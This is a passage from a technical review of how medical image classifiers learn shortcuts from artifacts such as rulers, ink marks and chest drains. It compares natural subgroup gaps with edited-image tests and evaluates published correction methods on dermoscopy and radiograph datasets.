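If the researcher has pooled the diagnoses, a gap can arise even when the cases are equally hard. In the study by Bissoto and colleagues, the prevalence of cardiomegaly ranged from 8% in one cluster to 61% in another. A classifier with a sensitivity of 0.60 and a specificity of 0.90 in both clusters would have an accuracy of 0.88 in the first and 0.72 in the second. Prevalence was only part of the explanation in that study, since sensitivity also ranged from 0.10 to 0.98.

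The tests can also disagree because an edit doesn't fully remove the artifact. Weng and colleagues attribute most of their failed edits to the network that guided the editor. Once that network no longer detected the artifact, it stopped guiding the editor to make further changes, even if a person could still see the artifact. When Xing and colleagues edited radiographs to add or remove a support device, an automatic detector classified only 73% of the edits as successful, though some of the apparent failures may have been detector errors.

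Xing and colleagues used six networks to check the same set of effusion edits automatically, and the share counted as successful ranged from 32% to 47%. The editing methods ranked in almost the same order under each network, so such checks are useful for choosing an editor but not for correcting a removal effect. *RoentMod* (2025) similarly criticizes *PRISM* for measuring the quality of its edits by changes in a classifier's predictions, which may not match what radiologists see.

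A small remnant can preserve most of an artifact's effect. Gurram and colleagues erased lesions rather than artifacts, but their results show how this happens:

| Edit | Lesions the model stopped reporting |
|---|---|
| Control edit elsewhere | 4.2% |
| Half the lesion erased | 19.6% |
| Whole lesion erased | 86.7% |

Erasing half the lesion produced less than a fifth of the effect of erasing all of it, so incomplete removal can make an effect look too small. A researcher who suspects this can erase a quarter, half and then all of each artifact, and finally a slightly wider area. If the effect is still growing at the last step, the earlier removal was incomplete, and the small effect it produced is not evidence that the classifier ignores the artifact.

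The artifact may instead hide part of the lesion. *Melanoma Clinical Decision Support System* lists stickers and pen marks among the features that made its dermoscopy images challenging. If ink covers the edge of a melanoma, an inpainting model will replace the ink with plausible skin but can't recover the edge. The classifier then does badly both before and after the edit, so the removal effect is close to zero even though the ink caused the errors.

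To check for this, the researcher can insert the same mark into two copies of each clean image, over the lesion in one and beside it in the other. If only the mark over the lesion causes errors, the classifier probably doesn't treat ink as a sign of either diagnosis. Retraining it to ignore ink wouldn't help much, so the clinic should wipe off the ink and take another photograph.

The classifier may also be using something that accompanies the artifact, such as the patient's position. Xing and colleagues note that patients with more severe effusion move less easily, so they are more likely to be lying down for the radiograph. Patients with drains are often in bed, so a classifier that has learned to associate lying down with disease could have a large natural gap for drains, even though erasing the drains would not change its predictions.

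Real images can help separate the effect of the drain from that of the patient's position. Among patients with the same diagnosis and no drain, the researcher compares the scores of those lying down with those standing, and then, among patients lying down, the scores of those with and without a drain. If the scores differ only in the first comparison, position or something related to it is the more likely shortcut.

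Mistaken attribution can happen in the other direction too. Earlier studies had found that classifiers performed differently on chest radiographs of men and women, but had not explained why. *Slicing Through Bias* suggests that chest drains were responsible. The classifiers relied on drains, and drains were not equally common in men and women.

When an artifact has several companions, a statistical test can narrow down which ones the model relies on. Rane and colleagues studied a model that estimates age from brain scans, and tested whether its estimates still depended on each of eight traits after accounting for true age and the other seven. They found no clear dependence on employment status or sex, although a standard method of reading the network's internal activity had ranked those two highest. Such a test can't rule out a companion that nobody recorded.

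A stronger check is to retrain the model on data in which the companion no longer predicts the diagnosis. Another model, from Rane and colleagues, identified binge drinkers from brain scans with 60.0% accuracy. After they retrained it on a sample in which sex and drinking were unrelated, accuracy fell to 53.3%, close to the 50% expected by chance. The second sample was smaller, which may account for some of the drop, but the original model had probably relied mostly on sex.

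Two artifacts can also cause an error together that neither causes alone. In a simplified linear classifier, Alavi shows that two shortcuts can outweigh the real signs of the disease even though changing either one alone does not alter the prediction, and an experiment with deep networks gave the same pattern. Suppose a classifier adds up points and calls any total above zero a melanoma. A harmless mole gets −3 points, and a ruler and an ink mark each add 2. Inserting only one of them gives −1, so neither edit causes an error, but a real photograph with both gets +1 and becomes a false alarm. Where two artifacts often occur together, the researcher should edit them separately and then together.

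### Effects with opposite signs

Case mix can outweigh the artifact's effect. Suppose a classifier treats drains as a sign of pneumothorax, so a visible drain raises its sensitivity by 0.10. But treatment has partly re-expanded the lungs of patients with drains, which makes the pneumothorax harder to see and by itself would lower sensitivity by 0.18. The natural gap is then −0.08, and someone who saw only that figure might conclude that drains confuse the classifier. If the gap becomes positive after the researcher matches patients on the visible size of the pneumothorax, the two tests are compatible, because the classifier relies on the drain but still misses more cases among patients who have one.

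Opposite signs can also arise because the two edits were made to images with different diagnoses. An artifact that pushes scores towards "malignant" raises sensitivity and lowers specificity, so its insertion effect is negative on benign images and its removal effect is positive on malignant ones. Nauta and colleagues found opposite signs with colour patches. The removal effect was positive on benign images and the insertion effect was negative on malignant ones, but both reflect the same tendency to call lesions with patches benign.

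Reporting the signed change in the melanoma score avoids this confusion, because a shift towards "malignant" is positive for either diagnosis. If the signs still differ within one diagnosis and matching doesn't explain it, the inserted artifact may be unlike the real ones. For example, thin and thick black frames shifted predictions in opposite directions.

### When the tests agree for the wrong reasons

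Suppose a classifier ignores drains. It detects 90% of pneumothoraces in patients with a drain and 78% in patients without one, because the pneumothoraces in patients with drains happen to be larger. The natural gap is +0.12. The researcher's image-editing tool erases part of the pneumothorax along with each drain, and sensitivity on the edited images falls to 78%. The measured removal effect is also +0.12, so the two tests agree even though the classifier doesn't use drains.

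Testing patients without pneumothorax might expose the error, because the editor can't erase a pneumothorax along with their drain. A classifier that relies on drains should give these patients higher scores when a drain is visible. If erasing the drain doesn't change their scores, the agreement among patients with pneumothorax is suspect.

Pasting a drain into clean images is another useful check, because pasting can't erase a pneumothorax unless the drain covers it. A generative editor would be less suitable, since it might add a pneumothorax along with the drain. Agreement between methods is more convincing when they have different weaknesses.

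### An order for the checks

The cheapest checks come first, and some of them can make the later ones unnecessary.

1. Split both results by diagnosis. This needs no new images and may remove the disagreement at once.
2. Run control edits and have experts inspect a sample of the real edits. If the edits are faulty, repair them before going further, because every later comparison with the edited images depends on them.
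3. Plot the severity trend for images with and without the artifact. This shows whether the groups overlap enough to match. If every large pneumothorax has a drain, matching will not work for large ones.
4. Match or weight the real images by severity, position and source. If the natural gap moves towards the edited-image effect, case mix explains at least part of the disagreement.
5. Edit in both directions within the same diagnosis. Insertion can't leave remnants of an old artifact, and removal doesn't depend on how realistic a new one looks, so each direction can expose a weakness in the other.
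6. Photograph the same subject again with and without the artifact, where that is ethical.

The last check is the most convincing because, like the ink study, it requires no digital editing or comparison between patients. Recording video may be even easier than taking repeated photographs. Gurram and colleagues paired frames from the same colonoscopy recording, one with a polyp and one without. A dermatologist could similarly record a lesion while moving a ruler into view.

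For chest drains, researchers can instead use existing radiographs taken shortly before and after a drain was removed. The lung may have changed in between, but a pair is still worth examining if a radiologist confirms that the pneumothorax looks the same in both.

### Which test to use for which decision

To decide whether a classifier relies on an artifact, researchers should prioritize an edited-image test that has passed its controls. A natural gap of zero does not outweigh that test's result, because case mix may be hiding the effect. Researchers should test both diagnoses and check scores as well as accuracy before concluding that a classifier does not rely on the artifact.

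A hospital's natural subgroup is a better guide than the edited images to how many errors the classifier will make there. The hospital should use the unadjusted error rate for each diagnosis, because the classifier will still make the errors that matching helps to explain.

A forecast of what would happen if practice changed needs both tests. In the earlier ruler example, 40% of benign lesions had a ruler in the photograph. The hospital can use real images for the lesions whose photographs would stay the same and edited images for the others:

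| Practice | Specificity, lesions now measured (40%) | Specificity, other lesions (60%) | Overall specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| As now | 0.60 (real) | 0.85 (real) | 0.75 |
| No rulers | 0.70 (ruler erased) | 0.85 (real) | 0.79 |
| Rulers in every photograph | 0.60 (real) | 0.65 (ruler inserted) | 0.63 |

The natural subgroups alone would suggest a specificity of 0.85 without rulers, an improvement of ten points instead of four. The forecasts in the table assume that the hospital keeps seeing the same kinds of patients and that the edits are accurate.

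After the hospital changes its practice, it can compare the forecast with real photographs. If it starts using rulers for every lesion, 100 harmless lesions would probably be enough to reveal a fall from 0.75 to 0.63. Confirming a rise from 0.75 to 0.79 after a ban on rulers would take at least 400.

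## Whether a correction that passes the edited-image test helps on real images

A researcher who finds that a classifier relies on rulers can try to correct it, for example by retraining it on images with rulers pasted in. If pasted rulers then stop changing its predictions, the classifier may have learned to ignore rulers, or only to ignore pasted ones. If the pasted rulers all had an unnaturally sharp edge, for instance, the classifier could learn to disregard anything with that edge while still treating a real ruler as a sign of cancer. Both corrections described earlier were incomplete. Nauta and colleagues retrained their colour-patch classifier on images with erased patches, but it still reacted to pasted ones. Pewton and colleagues trained networks on pasted dark corners, and the networks still depended on real ones.

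### Four results, before and after

The researcher can measure the edited-image effect before and after the correction, as well as accuracy on the natural subgroup, on real images without the artifact, and on images from another hospital. The table shows invented results for three possible corrections in the earlier example of harmless lesions.

| Harmless lesions | Before | Ignores all rulers | Ignores only pasted rulers | Ignores only this hospital's rulers |
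|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of inserting a ruler | −0.20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Specificity, real images with a ruler | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Specificity, real images without a ruler | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Specificity, another hospital's images with a ruler | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.55 |

All three corrections pass the edited-image test, but only one helps at both hospitals. The images without rulers are used to check whether a correction has damaged the classifier's general ability, since a network that gave every image the same score would also have an edited-image effect of zero. The researcher needs the same four results for melanomas, because a correction can reduce false alarms while making the classifier miss more cancers.

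The test should use a different kind of edit from the one used in training. If the classifier was trained on images with pasted rulers, erasing real rulers is a better test than pasting in more, because it measures how the classifier responds to real rulers.

Measuring a correction's improvement on real images takes fewer images than measuring a natural gap, because both versions of the classifier are tested on the same images. But any retraining changes some predictions, so the researcher should also retrain the classifier several times without the correction and compare the averages.

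### Why the natural gap need not close

Even the fully successful correction in the table leaves a natural gap of 0.70 − 0.85 = −0.15, because ignoring rulers eliminates the removal effect of −0.10 but not the case-mix difference. With a real classifier, the remaining gap could be larger or smaller, because retraining can change how accurately it classifies each group of lesions.

Forcing the gap to zero could create a new shortcut. If the case-mix difference stays at −0.15, the gap closes only if the removal effect becomes +0.15, and the classifier would then treat a ruler as a sign of a harmless lesion.

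A successful correction can also lower accuracy. Suppose a classifier detects 90% of pneumothoraces in patients with a drain, and would detect 80% if the drains were invisible. Once it ignores drains, its sensitivity in these patients falls to 80%. Any benefit has to come from other patients, such as those who have a pneumothorax but no drain yet. Bissoto and colleagues likewise warned in 2020 that an unbiased network may score lower than a biased one on an ordinary test set, which is why they built trap sets.

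### Gains on trap sets and in outside collections

For an outside test, the 2020 study used the Interactive Atlas of Dermoscopy, a teaching collection with many deliberately difficult cases. The researchers labelled the seven artifacts by hand in 872 of its dermoscopy images, as they had in the ISIC images.

One of the two corrections tested replaced everything outside the lesion with the average background of the training images, in both training and testing. The other was an existing method called Learning Not to Learn, in which the early layers of the network feed a diagnosis classifier and seven small artifact detectors. The detectors learn to find the artifacts, but the method reverses the training signal they send back to the early layers, so those layers learn to leave out the information the detectors need.

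These are the AUROCs for a ResNet-18 network:

| Correction | Trap set | Atlas, dermoscopy | Atlas, ordinary photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.447 | 0.722 | 0.658 |
| Background replaced | 0.624 | 0.705 | – |
| Learning Not to Learn | 0.514 | 0.760 | 0.682 |

Replacing the background helped most on the trap set but slightly lowered performance on the Atlas. Learning Not to Learn barely reached chance on the trap set but did best on the Atlas. Anything that stops a network from using the annotated artifacts improves its score on a trap set, even if it also removes useful information about the surrounding skin. The results for larger networks don't help answer the question, because the corrected network was a ResNet-152 and the uncorrected one had a different design.

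The artifacts also differed between the collections. A network trained to detect rulers in ISIC images had an AUROC of 0.982 on other ISIC images but 0.703 on the Atlas. For ink, the figures were 0.978 and 0.757. A correction that depends on a ruler detector may therefore transfer poorly too.

In their 2022 study, Bissoto and colleagues used 20,602 ISIC 2019 images, with artifact labels from networks they had trained on the hand-labelled images. They reported the correlations between artifacts and melanoma at three levels of bias. For rulers, these were:

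| Bias level | Correlation in training set | Correlation in test set |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.14 | 0.16 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | −0.07 |
| 1 | 0.35 | −0.34 |

This time they corrected the network with GroupDRO, a training method that concentrates on whichever group of images has the highest error. Each group was one combination of artifacts and diagnosis, such as malignant lesions with a ruler and dark corners, and the training data contained more than 90 groups. They also tested NoiseCrop, which crops each test image to the lesion and fills the remaining background with random noise.

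At the highest bias level, AUROC on the trap set was 0.58 with ordinary training, 0.68 with GroupDRO, and 0.74 with GroupDRO and NoiseCrop together. NoiseCrop alone raised the ordinary network's AUROC above 0.72. That network had evidently learned useful features of the lesions, but when artifacts were visible, they influenced its predictions more than those features did.

These gains carried over only partly to four outside test sets. GroupDRO helped at every bias level on PH2, a set of 200 images with dark corners like those in the training data. It didn't help on the dermoscopy images from Derm7pt, where dark corners are rare and the rulers have a different style. Adding NoiseCrop helped on PAD-UFES-20, a set of smartphone photographs with ink marks, but gave worse results than ordinary training on the other three sets.

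Bissoto and colleagues conclude that their networks had learned to avoid the artifacts in their training images rather than to rely on signs of disease. That fits most of the results, but GroupDRO also helped on Derm7pt's ordinary photographs when the training bias was high, even though the artifacts there differed from those in training. They also proposed the explanation after seeing the results, and four test sets are too few to confirm it. A stronger test would use a single outside collection and compare performance on images whose rulers resemble those in training with performance on images whose rulers don't.

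The researchers doubt that the noise itself caused NoiseCrop's losses, since it did no harm on ISIC images. They suspect that the networks also used other background cues that nobody had annotated, and that these cues made both ordinary training and GroupDRO look better than they should.

### Unlearning real ink and real rulers

Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei suggested that using seven artifact detectors at once may have made the 2020 correction less effective, because some detectors could interfere with others. They corrected for ink and rulers separately. To make ink a strong shortcut, they removed images of harmless lesions with ink from the training set and copied each image of a melanoma with ink 20 times, with random alterations. They did much the same for rulers.

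They compared Learning Not to Learn, Turning a Blind Eye, and a combination of the two. Turning a Blind Eye trains the network until the artifact detector's output is close to an even guess. They tested on the photographs from the ink study by Winkler's group, which show 130 lesions with and without ink. The rulers were added digitally to the unmarked photographs. The table gives the mean AUROC over six training runs.

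| Training method | No ink | Real ink | No ruler | Pasted ruler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.990 | 0.902 | 0.999 | 0.831 |
| Learning Not to Learn | 0.991 | 0.957 | 0.997 | 0.874 |
| Turning a Blind Eye | 0.998 | 0.917 | 0.992 | 0.938 |
| Combination | 0.998 | 0.949 | 0.999 | 0.958 |

The best method eliminated about 60% of the performance loss from ink and 75% of the loss from rulers, with little or no drop in performance on the clean images. The networks trained only on real ink and rulers, so they can't have learned to ignore an edit. The ink result is especially useful because the test images had real ink and came from a different hospital. The ruler result depends on how well pasted rulers represent real ones. Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei note that Winkler and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between pasted and real rulers, but that result was for another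 classifier.

The method in Turning a Blind Eye worked well for rulers but hardly at all for ink, where its AUROC gain of 0.015 was smaller than the standard deviation between runs. A method that corrects one artifact may therefore fail on another. AUROC is also a poor measure of false alarms at a fixed cut-off, which were the main harm in the original ink and ruler studies.

It is less clear that unlearning artifacts helps more generally. On five outside test sets, Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei got their best overall results by unlearning only the type of camera. Unlearning ink or rulers as well gave no overall benefit, but they didn't report separate results for outside images that contained those artifacts.

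### Natural artifacts in one study, inserted squares in another

*Towards Trustable Skin Cancer Diagnosis via Rewriting Model's Decision* (Yan, Yu and colleagues, 2023) tested a correction entirely on real images. It used 3,576 dermoscopy images to make five datasets. In each dataset, one artifact appeared in every training image of one diagnosis and in none of that diagnosis's test images.

The method scores each image for 12 clinical signs and 5 artifacts, using the network's internal activity. A person then names an artifact to ignore, and further training penalises the network if that artifact's score influences the diagnosis.

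| Artifact, and the diagnosis it accompanied in training | Accuracy, ordinary network | Accuracy, corrected network |
|---|---|---|
| Dark corners, melanoma | 60.9% | 83.2% |
| Dark borders, benign | 72.1% | 75.9% |
| Rulers, benign | 77.9% | 80.4% |
| Hair, benign | 64.3% | 74.9% |
| Air pockets, melanoma | 60.6% | 62.2% |

The gain for rulers could easily be due to chance, since accuracy varied by more than six points between runs. The gain for dark corners is much larger. The ordinary network detected 23.5% of melanomas without dark corners, and the corrected one detected 85.0%. Since the test set had equal numbers of each diagnosis, the overall accuracies imply that specificity fell from about 98% to 81%. Detecting more melanomas may be worth the extra false positives, but overall accuracy does not show this trade-off.

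These results show that the correction helps when images of the diagnosis that used to come with the artifact no longer contain it. They don't include the false-alarm rate for harmless lesions with dark corners, the real images on which this shortcut should cause the most errors. Yan and colleagues also examined artificial images with surgical markings, but only to find the shortcut, so their study can't show whether corrections would rank in the same order on real and edited images.

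*Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation* (Boland, Tsaftaris and Dahdouh, 2025) used only inserted artifacts: random noise, a square in a fixed place or a square in a random place, added to radiographs from CheXpert and skin images from ISIC 2017. The correction first trains a "teacher" network on a small set of images without the inserted artifact. A "student" network then learns from the biased images while matching the teacher's predictions at several depths in the network.

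The table shows their results for skin images. In training, a randomly placed square appeared in every image with one diagnosis and in no others. The sensitivity difference is the gap in sensitivity between diseased test images that fit this pattern and those that don't, so zero is best. The other columns give AUROC. CutOut masks areas of the training images, MixUp blends pairs of them, and CutMix swaps areas between them.

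| Training method | Sensitivity difference | Test images with squares | Clean test images | Outside images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.844 | 0.612 | 0.745 | 0.556 |
| MixUp | 0.754 | 0.585 | 0.652 | 0.534 |
| Rotation and flipping | 0.515 | 0.631 | 0.727 | 0.618 |
| CutOut | 0.277 | 0.639 | 0.758 | 0.583 |
| CutMix | 0.116 | 0.781 | 0.797 | 0.529 |
| Teacher and student | 0.074 | 0.805 | 0.807 | 0.666 |

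CutMix removed most of the effect of the squares and came second on both sets of ISIC images, but it came last on the outside images. The teacher-student method came first in every column. Among the other five methods, ranking on images with squares doesn't predict ranking on outside images (Kendall's tau is zero).

Chance may explain much of that disagreement, because the outside set had only 138 skin images. The two rankings agreed better in the radiograph experiments, which used 1,000 outside images. With all six methods included, tau was between 0.60 and 0.87 for the three artifacts inserted into radiographs, compared with 0.33 to 0.73 for skin. The teacher-student method ranked first on both the edited and the outside images in all six experiments, but only this method had the advantage of a teacher trained on images without the inserted artifact.

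The outside images contain no inserted squares or noise, so they show how well each network learned the disease but not whether it ignores a real artifact. The CheXpert images also kept their real chest drains throughout. A teacher can learn to rely on those drains and its student can learn the same reliance from it. The outside test might not reveal this if drains accompany pneumothorax at the other hospital too. Boland and colleagues name work on real shortcuts as the next step.

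Real artifacts may also be hard to keep out of the teacher's images. The student's results were noticeably worse when the fixed square appeared in just 5% of the teacher's diseased training images, though the randomly placed square did little harm even at 15%.

### Corrections inside the network

Some recent methods search a network for parts that respond to an artifact. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) describes two ways to correct a melanoma classifier that relied on rulers, plasters and reddish skin. One was to switch off 40 of the 512 units in a late layer. The other was to remove training images with these artifacts and retrain the network with artificial versions of the artifacts overlaid at random.

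Both corrections improved accuracy on real images without artifacts, with melanoma accuracy rising from 71.4% to 72.8%, but only retraining greatly reduced the effect of inserted artifacts. With the units turned off, adding a reddish tint still cut accuracy on other lesions by more than 20%. The two corrections would have been rated about equally on clean images alone.

Retraining had an advantage in the edited-image test because it also used images with overlaid artifacts, although its overlays were hand-made and the test's rulers and plasters came from real photographs. Accuracy on real, unedited images with rulers would show whether the advantage carries over, but the paper's main results do not include it.

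*S²COPE* (2026) corrects for colour patches by finding and removing training images that contain them. It found 83.4% of the patch images, and 95.5% of the images it selected did have a patch. After only the final classifier was retrained on the remaining images, inserting a patch still caused errors in 59.9% of the melanomas that the classifier had previously recognised, down from 74.9%. The patches left in the training set and the unchanged rest of the network may each explain part of the remaining effect. As in the study by Nauta and colleagues, the correction's effect on melanomas with real patches is unknown.

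Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues (2025), in *Ensuring Medical AI Safety*, worked with both natural and inserted artifacts. They start with a few images of an artifact, such as a plaster, and find the pattern of activity inside the network that distinguishes them. They then score every other image by how strongly it shows this pattern, and people check the highest-scoring images first. Used on test images, this method could reduce the work of assembling a natural subgroup, but images with faint or unusual plasters might score low and be left out. If researchers also use the pattern to correct the network, the test would then omit the images on which the correction is most likely to fail.

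### Retraining on edited radiographs

*RoentMod* describes the most extensive use of edited radiographs for correction among these studies, but the shortcuts it covers are other diseases, not artifacts. When the researchers used an image editor to add one disease to real, normal chest radiographs, four existing classifiers tended to give higher scores for other diseases as well. Some of those increases may have been correct, because radiologists found an enlarged heart in 92% of the images in which the editor was supposed to add only edema (fluid in the lungs).

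The researchers then trained a new classifier on 65,315 real radiographs from NIH-CXR14 and 136,000 artificial ones. Adding one disease to an image now had much less effect on the scores for other diseases. But the artificial training images and the test images came from the same editor, so this result alone can't rule out that the classifier had adapted to the editor.

The stronger evidence comes from real radiographs. The table shows the new classifier's gain in AUROC over a public model trained only on NIH-CXR14.

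| Disease | NIH-CXR14 | PadChest | CheXpert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarged heart | +0.03 | +0.02 | +0.07 |
| Edema | +0.19 | +0.03 | +0.05 |
| Pleural effusion | +0.05 | +0.01 | +0.03 |
| Pneumonia | +0.06 | +0.02 | +0.03 |
| Hernia | +0.11 | +0.11 | – |
| Lung mass | +0.06 | −0.01 | +0.01 |

The average gain was 0.08 on NIH-CXR14, 0.03 on PadChest and 0.04 on CheXpert. Training with edited images therefore seems to have helped on real images, including those from other hospitals, though less than expected from the internal results.

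The gains may not come mainly from fewer shortcuts. Within NIH-CXR14, they were largest for edema and hernia, which appear in only 268 and 191 of its 64,628 eligible radiographs. The artificial images gave the classifier thousands more examples of both, which could have helped even if it had never used a shortcut. The public model was also trained with a different procedure, so the comparison isn't a strict before-and-after test. The researchers could separate these explanations by training the same network on the same number of artificial images of each disease, but with diseases occurring together as often as they do in real patients.

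The new classifier also tended to score one disease too low when another was present, because it learned from edited images in which the editor was told to add only one disease. Separate results for real patients with two diseases would show whether this causes missed diagnoses, but the published AUROCs combine those patients with everyone else.
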